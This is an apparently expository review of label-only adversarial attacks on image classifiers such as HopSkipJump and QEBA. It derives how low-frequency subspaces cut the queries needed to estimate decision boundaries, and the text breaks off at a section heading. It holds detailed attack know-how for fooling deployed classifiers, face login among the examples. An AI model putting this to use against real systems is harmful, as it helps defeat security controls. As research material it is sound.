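# Low-frequency and reduced-dimension subspaces in decision-based adversarial attacks

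## What does a label-only attack do, and why are images expensive for it?

A decision-based (or label-only) adversarial attack slightly changes a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it. The attacker sees only the labels the classifier returns, so the attack works by trial and error. It needs many trials because a picture contains many numbers and each trial returns a single label. Since about 2018, researchers have reduced the number of trials by trying only smooth, coarse changes, called low-frequency patterns.

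An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size in this field, consists of 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. That count is the full dimension d, and the picture is a point in d-dimensional space. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier's label changes. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

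In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts these attacks by what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's inner workings, a score-based attacker sees the classifier's confidence in each label, and a decision-based attacker sees only the final label. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued for studying the label-only case because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of face log-in on a phone, where the user learns only whether the phone let them in.

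A query consists of submitting one picture and receiving one label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) point out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that queries take time and money. Online services charge for queries, limit their rate, and may treat a stream of nearly identical pictures as fraud. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge for attacks without inside access.

### How big is the change?

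Any label-only attack can succeed with a large enough change, so papers compare attacks by how small a change they reach on a given number of queries. Write v for the change, a list of d numbers. Three measures of distortion are common:

- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of v: square every entry, add up, take the square root.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry of v, ignoring sign.
- The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by d.

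Guo, Frank and Weinberger (*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, 2018) count an untargeted attack as successful once the MSE falls below 0.001. At d = 150,528, this threshold corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of √(0.001 × 150,528) ≈ 12.27. A typical colour value then changes by √0.001 ≈ 0.032, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank two changes to an image in opposite orders. Switching one colour value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms, while moving every value by 0.032 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.032. None of the three measures distinguishes fine grain from smooth blotches, though people can see the difference.

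### The boundary and the attack loop

An attack on an image succeeds when the classifier gives the altered image a different label or, in a targeted attack, the label the attacker chose. A surface called the decision boundary separates the images that meet this condition from those that don't. The smallest successful change moves the original image to the nearest point on this boundary.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) builds on earlier findings that the decision boundary curves very little near ordinary images, so a small patch of it is nearly flat. The shortest way to cross a flat patch is along the direction perpendicular to it, called the boundary normal. A white-box attacker can calculate the normal, but a label-only attacker has to estimate it from labels.

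The first attack of this kind to work on large photographs, the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, made no such estimate. It took a random walk along the boundary, keeping each move that left the picture mislabelled and throwing the others away. Chen and colleagues saw that the rejected moves also carry information about where the boundary lies. Their attack, HopSkipJump, set the pattern for many successors. It repeats this loop:

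1. Take a picture that is already on the successful side, however unlike the original: the original blended with heavy noise or, for a targeted attack, any picture of the wanted class. Blend it towards the original, using binary search (halving the interval at each query) to stop just on the successful side of the boundary.
2. Add B small random perturbations to this boundary point, one at a time, and submit each result.
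3. Average the perturbations, reversing the sign of those that landed on the failed side. The average is the estimate of the normal.
4. Step along the estimate, further into the successful region. In round t the first step tried is the current distance to the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the label is right.
5. Return to the boundary by another binary search towards the original, and begin the next round there.

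A two-dimensional example shows why steps 4 and 5 bring the picture closer to the original. The original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the horizontal line at height 1, and the attack succeeds above that line. The current boundary point is (3, 1), about 3.2 from the original. A step of 3 straight up, along the normal to the boundary, leads to (3, 4). The straight line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.75, 1), which is 1.25 from the original.

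Step 2 uses nearly all the queries. Chen and colleagues set B to 100 in the first round and increase it with √t, while their binary search needs only about 26 queries per round at this image size. With these settings, their maximum of 25,000 queries per image is enough for about fifty rounds, and about 95% of those queries are used to estimate the normal.

### The estimate, with four samples

In symbols, with x the boundary point, the estimate is

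G = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u

The sum runs over B random directions u, each of length 1. The small number δ sets how far from x the attack tests, and φ is +1 if the tested picture lies on the successful side and −1 if it does not.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, the original label is "cat", and the boundary through x separates "cat" from "dog". Let the boundary's true normal be (0.6, 0.8), pointing to the dog side. The attacker has only the labels of four samples, not this vector.

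| Direction u | Label at x + δu | φ | φ times u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | dog | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | dog | +1 | (0, 1) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | dog | +1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | cat | −1 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The last column adds up to (1.2, 2.4), and dividing by four gives G = (0.3, 0.6). This is about 10 degrees off the true normal, which is good for four labels. The estimate works because, after the sign change, every vector in the last column points partly towards the dog side. Those parts add up, while the sideways parts point in various directions and tend to cancel.

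Li et al. and Rahmati et al. use the same signed average. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses it, but applies it to random vectors in a latent space, an internal coding of images, instead of to pixels. Other label-only attacks don't use it. *GuidedRay* (2026) lists some that adjust a search direction according to how the size of the perturbation changes, and others that use the boundary's geometry.

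### Why 150,528 dimensions spoil it

In two dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a component of average size 0.64 along the normal. In d dimensions, the squares of the d components must add up to 1 and a random draw favours no axis, so the typical component along the normal is about 1/√d. For d = 150,528 that is 1/388, or 0.0026, which puts the sample at 89.85 degrees to the normal, almost parallel to the boundary. The sample's label depends on the sign of that small component, but the attack averages the whole vector, so all the other components add noise.

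Each label gives one yes-or-no answer about a direction with d = 150,528 components. Li and colleagues calculate that with B = 100 labels, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true normal to the decision boundary is only about 0.02 (1 would be perfect, 0 useless). More labels help slowly, since the cosine grows with the square root of B/d.

The attack can still make progress with such an estimate. Suppose a flat boundary lies 1 unit from the original and the current picture is 50 units from the original. A step of 50 units along an estimate with cosine 0.02 moves the picture 1 unit above the boundary and nearly 50 units sideways. After the attack returns the picture to the boundary, it is about 35 units from the original. The same step along the exact normal would have reduced that distance to about 1.4 units.

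High dimension also makes the attack more sensitive to error in the binary search, which never stops exactly on the boundary. The samples move so little along the normal that even a tiny remaining gap can put almost all of them on the same side, where they get the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore make the search finer as d grows, choose δ to match, and subtract the average sign from each φ before averaging.

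Chen and colleagues' measurements are consistent with larger images needing more queries, but they don't isolate the effect of size. They attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 pictures in 10 classes, and for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes that they rescaled to 224 × 224. The ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values, so the same change per value gives an ℓ2 norm 7 times as large. After 5,000 queries, the targeted attack reached a median ℓ2 norm of 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 38.79 on ImageNet, which is still about 13 times as large after dividing by 7. For untargeted attacks, the adjusted gap was about 1.6 times at 5,000 queries and had disappeared by 20,000. The number of classes and the networks also differed, and Chen and colleagues only conjecture that the query budget depends on dimension and on how smooth the boundary is.

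### Drawing smooth perturbations instead

An attacker can make each sample more useful by picking n independent directions, with n much smaller than d = 150,528, and building every perturbation from them. The perturbations these directions can make form a subspace of dimension n, and n/d is the kept fraction. Whether this helps depends on how much of the normal lies inside the subspace. Attackers usually choose a subspace of smooth patterns, which they can construct in two simple ways.

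The first recipe uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a row of pixels as a weighted sum of cosine waves. For a row of N pixels, numbered i = 0 to N − 1, wave number j has the value

c × cos(π(i + ½)j / N)

at pixel i, where c is √(1/N) for the flat wave j = 0 and √(2/N) for all the others. A row of four pixels has four waves. The last column below gives the weight of each wave in the row (9, 7, 4, 4).

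| Wave j | Values at the four pixels | Weight in (9, 7, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | −0.61 |

Multiplying the row by a wave pixel by pixel and adding the products gives that wave's weight. For wave 1 that is 9 × 0.65 + 7 × 0.27 − 4 × 0.27 − 4 × 0.65, which comes to 4.08 if the wave's values aren't rounded. Multiplying each wave by its weight and adding all four gives back the row exactly. Using only the first two waves gives (8.7, 7.1, 4.9, 3.3), a smoothed version of the row. Guo and colleagues note that the transform preserves length with these values of c. In this example, the squares of the pixels and the squares of the weights both add up to 162. A perturbation of length 1 in the weights therefore also has length 1 in the pixels.

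An attack runs the transform backwards. It draws random weights for the coarse waves, sets the other weights to zero and adds up the weighted waves. For example, weights of 2 and −3 for waves 0 and 1 give the perturbation (−0.96, 0.19, 1.81, 2.96), which is a gentle slope.

In two dimensions, each pattern is the product of one wave running across the picture and one running down it. The weights, or coefficients, fill a grid the same size as the picture, with the flat pattern in the top-left corner and finer patterns towards the right and the bottom. The low-frequency subspace is spanned by the coarse patterns in a block at the top-left corner. A block of 28 × 28 in each colour gives n = 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352, which is 1/64 of the coefficients. The finest wave in that block takes about eight pixels to go from crest to trough, so neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts and the perturbation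 looks like soft blotches rather than the grain of ordinary random noise.

In the second recipe, Li and colleagues draw a small random image, 56 × 56 in each colour, and enlarge it to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels along straight lines between the old values, across and down. This gives a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, 1/16 as many as the full space. On the four-pixel row, drawing −1 and 3 for the two ends and filling in between gives (−1, 0.33, 1.67, 3), very close to the slope the two cosine waves made.

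The cosine patterns are all perpendicular to one another, but the patches produced by enlarging neighbouring pixels of the small image are not, because they overlap. This difference seems to matter little in practice. Li and colleagues found that the two subspaces behaved alike in their attack, and attributed this to both relying on the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

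## How much can a subspace improve the estimate of the boundary normal?

On a nearly flat boundary, the benefit of a subspace depends on the kept fraction n/d and the captured share γ, which is the length of the unit normal's projection onto the subspace. γ ranges from 0, when the normal is perpendicular to the subspace, to 1, when the normal lies inside it. For the same number of labels, sampling from the subspace multiplies the cosine between the estimate and the true normal by γ√(d/n).

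### The expected cosine on a flat boundary

A random unit direction u has component a along the unit normal N. On a flat boundary the label φ is the sign of a, so each vector φu in the average has component |a| along N. In high dimension d, a is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so the mean of |a| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations. Each label therefore contributes √(2/(πd)) along N on average, or 0.0021 for d = 150,528.

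Suppose that the B sampled directions are perpendicular to one another. Their contributions along N add up to about B√(2/(πd)). By Pythagoras, a sum of B perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √B, whatever their signs. The cosine is the first quantity divided by the second:

E[cos] ≈ B√(2/(πd)) / √B = √(2B/(πd))

The bell curve is the only approximation here. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids it and derives the exact value, √B × Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The derivation is for Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that averages signs in the same way to estimate how to turn a search direction. At d = 150,528, the exact and approximate values agree to five digits.

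Seeing the size of each component a, and not just its sign, would improve the attacker's estimate only a little, because the high dimension limits it far more than the missing scores do. With the sizes, the attacker could compute the projection of N onto the B sampled directions, which has a cosine of about √(B/d) with N. Seeing only signs multiplies this cosine by about 0.80, and about 1.57 times as many samples make up the difference.

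Suppose the space has three dimensions, the normal is N = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), and the attacker samples only from the subspace of vectors (u₁, u₂, 0). The component of a sample along N is 0.48u₁ + 0.36u₂, so the third coordinate of N never affects a label. The attacker therefore faces a two-dimensional problem. Its normal is (0.48, 0.36), which has length γ = 0.6, rescaled to the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). If the attacker's estimate has cosine c with (0.8, 0.6, 0), its cosine with the true normal is 0.6c.

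The same holds for any subspace. Inside it, the attacker estimates the direction of the projected normal in n dimensions instead of d, and the cosine with the full normal is smaller by a factor of γ:

E[cos] ≈ γ√(2B/(πn))

### QEBA's theorem, and what happens when the boundary curves

Li and colleagues prove a version of this result that allows for curvature, as Theorem 1 of the QEBA paper. They work with a score S, which is the classifier's confidence in the wanted class minus its highest confidence in any other class. S is zero on the boundary and positive on the successful side, and the attacker sees only its sign. Its gradient ∇S points along the boundary normal. The theorem makes three assumptions:

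- The gradient of S is L-Lipschitz near the boundary point x: between two nearby points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. This limits how sharply the boundary can bend.
- The B sampled directions are perpendicular to one another, so B can't exceed n.
- The n vectors that span the subspace have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix W, this is the condition WᵀW = I.

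Then, writing γ for what Li and colleagues call ρ,

(2(1 − w²)^((n−1)/2) − 1) × cₙγ√(B/n) ≤ E[cos] ≤ cₙγ√(B/n), where w = Lδ / (2‖∇S‖)

Here δ is the distance from x at which the attack tests, and cₙ is a number that depends only on n. Li and colleagues place cₙ between 2/π and 1. The exact expression in their proof is equivalent to Ma and colleagues' gamma-function formula, which gives 0.90 for n = 2 and falls towards √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 as n grows. The upper bound is therefore the flat-boundary result, and the lower bound approaches it as δ approaches zero.

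The lower bound accounts for labels that the boundary's curvature could make wrong. If S has a constant slope, a step of length δ in direction u changes S by δ‖∇S‖a. Curvature can add or subtract at most Lδ²/2. When |a| is larger than w, the slope term outweighs the curvature term, so the label is the one a flat boundary would give. When |a| is smaller than w, the label could be wrong, and the lower bound assumes that every such label is.

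The bracket in the lower bound equals 1 when w is 0 and reaches 0 when w is about 1.18/√n, beyond which the theorem guarantees nothing. In the QEBA experiments, δ is the current distance to the original divided by d. At a distance of 50 and with n = 9,408, the bracket stays positive as long as L/‖∇S‖ is below 73. This ratio is also an upper limit on the boundary's curvature, so a value of 73 would allow bends with a radius as small as 0.014. With samples from the full space, the ratio must stay below 18, so the guarantee appears to hold for four times as much curvature in the subspace.

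This overstates the advantage, because the printed bound seems to contain an error. Inside the subspace, the attacker can measure only the projected slope, γ‖∇S‖, which should replace ‖∇S‖ in the definition of w. At γ = 0.5, this lowers the limit from 73 to about 37, which is twice the full-space value. The corrected tolerance for curvature improves by a factor of γ√(d/n), as the cosine does.

Chen and colleagues had already bounded a different effect of curvature. With unlimited samples, the HopSkipJump estimate converges to an average direction, which can deviate from the normal when the boundary is curved. They prove that the cosine between the two is at least 1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²), which is why they make δ proportional to 1/d. Theorem 1 gives the number of labels the attack needs to get near that average, which their result does not cover.

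QEBA's sampling departs slightly from the assumptions. It draws its directions independently and doesn't make them perpendicular, but this hardly matters with 100 draws in 9,408 dimensions, because two draws are typically within a degree of perpendicular. The third assumption holds for the cosine patterns but not for the enlarged small images, where random pixel values make some directions of the subspace more likely than others. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* gives lower and upper bounds for both linear and nonlinear projections.

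### When does a subspace pay?

Dividing the subspace formula by the full-space formula gives the gain in accuracy, γ√(d/n). Accuracy grows with the square root of B, so the number of queries needed for a given accuracy falls by a factor of γ²d/n, the square of that gain.

In the second expression, γ² is the share of the normal's squared length that lies in the subspace. The kept fraction n/d is the share that would lie there if the normal were spread evenly over all directions. The subspace reduces the number of queries by a factor of γ² divided by n/d. For example, a subspace that holds a quarter of the normal's squared length in a sixteenth of the directions reduces the number of queries by a factor of four.

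A subspace of random directions therefore gains nothing. It has no bias towards the normal, so it contains about n/d of the normal's squared length, and its γ is about √(n/d), as Li and colleagues note. With n = 9,408, γ is 0.25. The estimate matches the projected normal four times as well as a full-space estimate matches the full normal, but multiplying by γ cancels this gain. An attacker who picked a subspace with γ below √(n/d) would do worse than with no restriction.

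The table applies the formula to square blocks of cosine patterns in 224 × 224 colour pictures.

| Block in each colour | n | n/d | γ needed to break even | Query saving if γ = 0.5 | Query saving if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 1/4 | 0.5 | none | 4-fold |
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 1/64 | 0.125 | 16-fold | 64-fold |

Each block contains the smaller ones, so γ can only stay the same or fall as the block shrinks. The column for γ = 0.5 holds γ fixed and therefore doesn't predict the effect of shrinking the block. Going from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28 improves the estimate only if γ falls by less than half. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang et al., 2021) proves that a best scale exists for projected estimates. That scale depends on how the normal is spread over frequencies,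 which researchers have to measure.

Ma and colleagues derive a similar break-even condition for single directions. Their attack calculates a direction on a surrogate, a different classifier that the attacker can inspect, and adds it to a set of random ones. When the number of sampled directions is small compared with d, this addition improves the estimate's expected squared cosine with the true gradient if the surrogate direction's own squared cosine exceeds about 2/(πd). A cosine of 0.0144 is enough for a picture of 32 × 32 pixels. Even a poor guess can help because random directions are, on average, so poorly aligned with the gradient.

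The quality of the estimate also depends on how the attack weights a good direction. Ma and colleagues' simpler variant gives every direction the same weight, plus or minus 1. With 200 directions on 32 × 32 images, its expected cosine is higher than it would be without a surrogate only when the surrogate direction's cosine is between about 0.014 and 0.61. Above that range, equal weights dilute a direction that was already better than the average. Their other variant uses extra queries to measure how much to weight each surrogate direction.

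### The numbers for QEBA

Li and colleagues use B = 100 samples per estimate and n = 9,408. They report reaching γ = 0.5 at this subspace dimension. The formulas then give:

- full space: √(2 × 100 / (π × 150,528)) = 0.021
- subspace: 0.5 × √(2 × 100 / (π × 9,408)) = 0.041

The subspace reduces the angle between the estimate and the true normal only from 88.8 to 87.6 degrees. But without the subspace, the attacker would need 400 samples per estimate instead of 100 to reach 87.6 degrees.

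The QEBA paper gives the cosine for the subspace as "around 0.06", which its stated inputs can't yield. With cₙ at its largest allowed value of 1, the upper bound is 0.5 × √(100/9,408) = 0.052. A cosine of 0.06 would require a captured share of about 0.73, or about 213 samples per estimate. The difference changes the predicted reduction in queries, because going from 0.02 to 0.06 would imply a ninefold reduction, while the formula gives fourfold. It doesn't affect the attack's measured results, which don't depend on this calculation.

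### From one estimate to a whole attack

A fourfold reduction in the queries needed for each estimate does not necessarily reduce the total fourfold, since an attack could also use rougher estimates and more rounds. A simple model relates the two reductions. It was derived for this report, not taken from published work, and it assumes that the boundary is flat all the way from the current picture to the point nearest the original, which is a stronger assumption than flatness around x.

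Let h be the shortest distance from the original to the boundary and D the distance to the current boundary point. The attack tries a new unit direction v, perpendicular to the line from the original to the current point, and looks for the nearest boundary point in the plane that contains this line and v. The part of the normal N that lies in this plane has component h/D along the line and component a along v. The nearest boundary point in the plane is at distance h divided by the length of that part. Writing D′ for the new distance, this gives

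1/D′² = 1/D² + a²/h²

Each round thus adds a²/h² to 1/D². In HopSkipJump, v is roughly the estimated normal, because a poor estimate is almost perpendicular to any given line, and a is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and N. Because a² is about 2B/(πd), and so proportional to B, the total progress depends on the total number of labels and not on how the attack divides them into rounds. Sampling from a subspace multiplies a² by γ²d/n, which divides the number of labels needed for the whole attack by the same factor.

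In the earlier example, with h = 1 and a starting distance of 50, one full-space round of 100 labels reduces the distance to 35, and four rounds reduce it to 22. In a subspace with γ = 0.5 and n = 9,408, a single round of 100 labels reduces it to 22. These figures are for an attack that chooses the best step length each time, which HopSkipJump's fixed schedule only approximates, and they exclude the queries for binary search.

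An experiment by Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) in *PopSkipJump* fits this model. They multiplied HopSkipJump's usual number of samples per estimate by factors from 1 to 5. Larger samples gave more progress per round, as expected, but the attack's performance for a given total number of queries seemed not to depend on the factor. Their images were 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, so the finding supports the model only indirectly for larger photographs.

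Some attacks, such as *SurFree* (2020), try one random direction at a time instead of averaging over several. SurFree's analysis treats this as coordinate descent (improving one coordinate after another) along random axes. The same equation applies, but a is now the component of N along a single random direction. The average size of a is √(2/(πd)) in the full space and γ√(2/(πn)) in the subspace, so the ratio is again γ√(d/n). The average of a² rises from 1/d to γ²/n, so the expected progress per direction improves by a factor of γ²d/n.

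Trying one direction takes several queries, because the attack must find which way to turn and how far to go. If each direction takes as many queries in the subspace as in the full space, the subspace reduces queries by the same factor as it reduces directions. A random subspace gives no benefit here either.

### The ceiling, and where the full space overtakes

The subspace limits how accurate an estimate inside it can be, however many queries the attack uses. Ma and colleagues state that, among the unit vectors in any subspace, the one with the highest cosine to a given vector is that vector's normalised projection onto the subspace. For the boundary normal, this highest cosine is γ. At γ = 0.5, the estimate is at least 60 degrees away from the true normal.

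The formula γ√(2B/(πn)) doesn't show this ceiling because it holds only for perpendicular directions, and there are at most n of those. At B = n, the cosine is 0.80γ. The number of independent samples can exceed n, and for these Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a formula that levels off. They needed it because their attack, PopSkipJump, targets classifiers whose labels are partly random and must calculate how many extra samples will compensate for the noise.

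Their argument looks at each coordinate of the average separately. It uses samples whose coordinates are independent bell-curve draws with standard deviation 1, which in high dimension is nearly the same as drawing random directions. The coordinate of the average along the normal settles near √(2/π). Each of the other d − 1 coordinates is pure noise, with mean 0 and variance 1/B. The squared cosine is the square of the first coordinate divided by the sum of all the squares. Writing κ for 2/π and treating d − 1 as d, this gives

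cos² ≈ κB / (κB + d)

This agrees with the earlier formula for small B and approaches 1 for very large B. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that their version becomes exact as B and d grow together, and they compare it with simulations for values from 10 to 10,000.

The comparison with a subspace is again an original derivation. In a subspace, n takes the place of d and the factor γ² comes in front:

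cos² ≈ γ²κB / (κB + n)

The subspace starts ahead if γ² is larger than n/d, and for any γ below 1 the full space eventually overtakes it. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of samples at which this happens:

B = (π/2) × (γ²d − n) / (1 − γ²)

For γ = 0.5, d = 150,528 and n = 9,408, the fraction is (37,632 − 9,408) / 0.75 = 37,632, and B is about 59,000 samples for a single estimate. The table shows how the advantage shrinks as the number of samples approaches this value.

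| Samples per estimate, B | Cosine, full space | Cosine, subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 10,000 | 0.201 | 0.318 |
| 59,000 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 200,000 | 0.677 | 0.482 |

HopSkipJump stays far below the crossover, since it uses only about 700 samples per estimate even in its fiftieth round. With so few samples, the subspace keeps almost all of its twofold advantage in accuracy. The crossover is lower when the subspace captures a smaller share of the normal, but with γ = 0.3 and n = 2,352 it is still at about 19,000 samples, far more than one estimate uses.

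The ceiling can affect a whole attack sooner than it affects a single estimate, because each round builds on earlier ones. In the flat-boundary model, an attack that moves only within the subspace and along lines to the original can't bring the picture much closer to the original than h/γ, which at γ = 0.5 is twice the smallest possible change. An attack in the full space gets closer than that after roughly 60,000 labels across all rounds. With a large budget, a restricted attack can therefore end with a larger distortion than an unrestricted one, even though its distortion was smaller for most of the attack.

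## Is it low frequency that helps, or only having fewer dimensions?

The evidence favours low frequency, but most of it comes from experiments other than label-only attacks. A low-frequency subspace has fewer directions than the full space, and those directions are smooth. If the saving in queries came only from having fewer directions, any equally small set of patterns would work as well, including very fine ones. An attack using coarse patterns would need fewer queries than one using the same number of fine patterns only if smoothness also mattered.

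On a flat boundary, the formula for the query saving, γ²d/n, counts against the explanation that having fewer dimensions is enough to help. If all the cosine patterns are split into 64 groups of equal size, the groups together contain the whole normal. Their values of γ² therefore add up to 1, and their savings average a factor of exactly 1, the same as with no restriction. If the coarsest group has γ = 0.5, it saves queries 16-fold. The other 63 groups share the remaining three quarters of the normal's squared length, so their average saving is a factor of 0.76, which is worse than no restriction.

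This argument holds only if the boundary is flat, and it doesn't show which group of frequencies helps. Testing that requires an experiment that keeps n fixed and changes only the frequencies.

### Random noise in smaller and smaller blocks

Guo and colleagues supported their choice of low frequencies by testing random noise. They added noise of a fixed ℓ2 norm to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the label given by ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changed. They drew the noise either from the full space or from a low-frequency block that kept a fraction r of the frequencies along each axis, and tested norms of up to 20. A norm of 20 changes a typical colour value by about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 13 of the 255 steps.

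Noise from the full space changed the fewest labels. Noise from a block with r of about 1/8, which keeps 1/64 of the dimensions, was more effective than noise from larger or smaller blocks.

The test can't show whether low frequency itself helps or only having fewer dimensions, because each block has both fewer dimensions and lower frequencies than the one before. The test doesn't include a high-frequency block with equally few dimensions for comparison.

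It does rule out the simplest version of the dimension explanation, that any small subspace would help. Random subspaces don't help here either, even if the boundary curves, because noise drawn from them has on average the same distribution as noise from the full space. But fine cosine patterns are not random directions, and a classifier might react strongly to any regular pattern, coarse or fine.

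The flat-boundary argument can't rule out that possibility here, because the noise in this test is too large. Guo and colleagues also ran a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and the changes it found had an average MSE of 2.78 × 10⁻⁵, an ℓ2 norm of about 2. Noise of norm 20 from the full space typically moves a picture only 0.05 along any one normal. To cross a flat boundary at distance 2, the noise would have to fall about 40 standard deviations from its mean, or about five even in the best block with γ = 1. The labels that did change must therefore belong mostly to pictures that were unusually close to a boundary or had a boundary that bends towards them.

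### Masks of equal size

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, supplied the missing comparison for attacks that use gradients. They worked with ImageNet pictures of 299 × 299 pixels and restricted each perturbation with a mask, which sets some of its cosine weights to zero. They used four kinds of mask:

- The low mask keeps a square block at the coarse corner of the grid, with a side of 256, 128, 64 or 32. These blocks hold 73%, 18%, 4.6% and 1.1% of the patterns.
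- The high mask keeps the same number of patterns in the outermost rows and columns, where the finest ones are.
- The middle mask also keeps the same number, and removes equally many from the coarse and the fine end.
- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns. Its results are averages over three draws.

The middle band is finer than its name suggests because only a few of the patterns in the grid are coarse, so removing equal numbers from both ends leaves a band far from the coarse corner. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, the middle band that matches the 128 × 128 block begins at about wave 191 of 299, which goes from crest to trough in 1.6 pixels. The middle bands for the two smaller sizes begin even higher. The experiment therefore did not test a small band just above the low block.

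Sharma and colleagues used the Momentum Iterative Method, which steps repeatedly along the sign of the classifier's gradient and carries over part of each earlier step. They limited the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm to 16/255 for untargeted attacks, with 1 or 10 steps, and to 32/255 for targeted attacks, with 10 steps. They attacked 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The targets included a normally trained classifier (NasNet), an adversarially trained classifier, and the competition's four best defences, each of which alters the picture before passing it to the adversarially trained classifier. One defence uses a trained denoiser, one randomly resizes and pads the picture, one applies a mixture of shifts, shears, zooms and rotations, and one applies median smoothing.

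The low mask beat the other three masks in every setting. Whether it also beat the unrestricted attack depended on the target.

| Target | Source of the gradient | Low mask compared with no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | The target itself | Worse |
| Normally trained | Other normally trained classifiers | No better |
| Adversarially trained | The target itself | Better with 1 step and when targeted; no better untargeted with 10 steps |
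| Adversarially trained, with one of the four defences | The target without the defence | Much better in all cases |
| Adversarially trained, with or without a defence | Other classifiers | Much better untargeted; no success when targeted |

The low-frequency attack did about equally well on the normally trained and the adversarially trained classifier. It led because the unrestricted attack did much worse on the adversarially trained one. The low-frequency attack also succeeded as often against a classifier with the competition-winning denoiser as against the same classifier without it, even when the attack was targeted.

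Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training mainly removed weaknesses outside the low-frequency subspace. They leave open whether low-frequency weaknesses are harder to remove, or whether the attacks used in training rarely produced low-frequency examples.

They repeated the experiment with perturbations smoothed in two other ways, by blurring them and by shrinking and re-enlarging them. Both gave the same trends, so the result doesn't depend on the cosine transform. In a later version of their paper, Guo and colleagues cite the poor results of the high-frequency perturbations as evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from having fewer dimensions.

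The advantage over the unrestricted attack was absent on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier there, with 10 steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. These are the success rates:

| Block kept in each colour | Gradient from the target | Gradient from another adversarially trained classifier | Gradient from a normally trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (everything) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
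| 24 × 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Smaller blocks never helped on CIFAR-10. The last column is not very informative, because the classifier mislabels 12.9% of pictures even without an attack. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to picture size, since a 32 × 32 picture can contain only a limited range of frequencies. But they report only low-frequency masks for CIFAR-10, so the table doesn't show whether a low-frequency block would still work better than a high-frequency block of the same size.

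The low-frequency changes were also easier to see. At an ℓ∞ norm of 16/255, the unrestricted changes were imperceptible, while those from blocks of 128 × 128 or smaller were visible. A person would still recognize what the picture showed, such as a standing woman. The comparison with the unrestricted attack therefore matched the ℓ∞ norm of the changes but not their visibility.

### What carries over to label-only attacks

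A more accurate estimate of the normal doesn't help an attacker who has the gradient. On a flat boundary, the restriction can therefore only hurt this attacker, unless the unrestricted attack stops before it finds a good direction. That probably happened on the adversarially trained classifier, where the attack took a single step. So the low-frequency mask's worse results on normally trained classifiers aren't evidence against it saving queries in label-only attacks.

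The ranking of the masks is more relevant. Masks of equal size have the same n, so on a flat boundary the one with the largest γ is best for both kinds of attacker. The low mask consistently does best, which suggests that it has the largest γ.

This inference is not certain, because Sharma and colleagues limited the ℓ∞ norm. Under that limit, the best attack on a flat boundary moves every value by the full amount allowed, and its effect depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, not its ℓ2 length. A ranking by success under an ℓ∞ limit could therefore differ from a ranking by γ. Their gradients also came from points close to the original picture, whereas a label-only attack makes its first estimates at boundary points far from it.

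### Comparisons that use only labels

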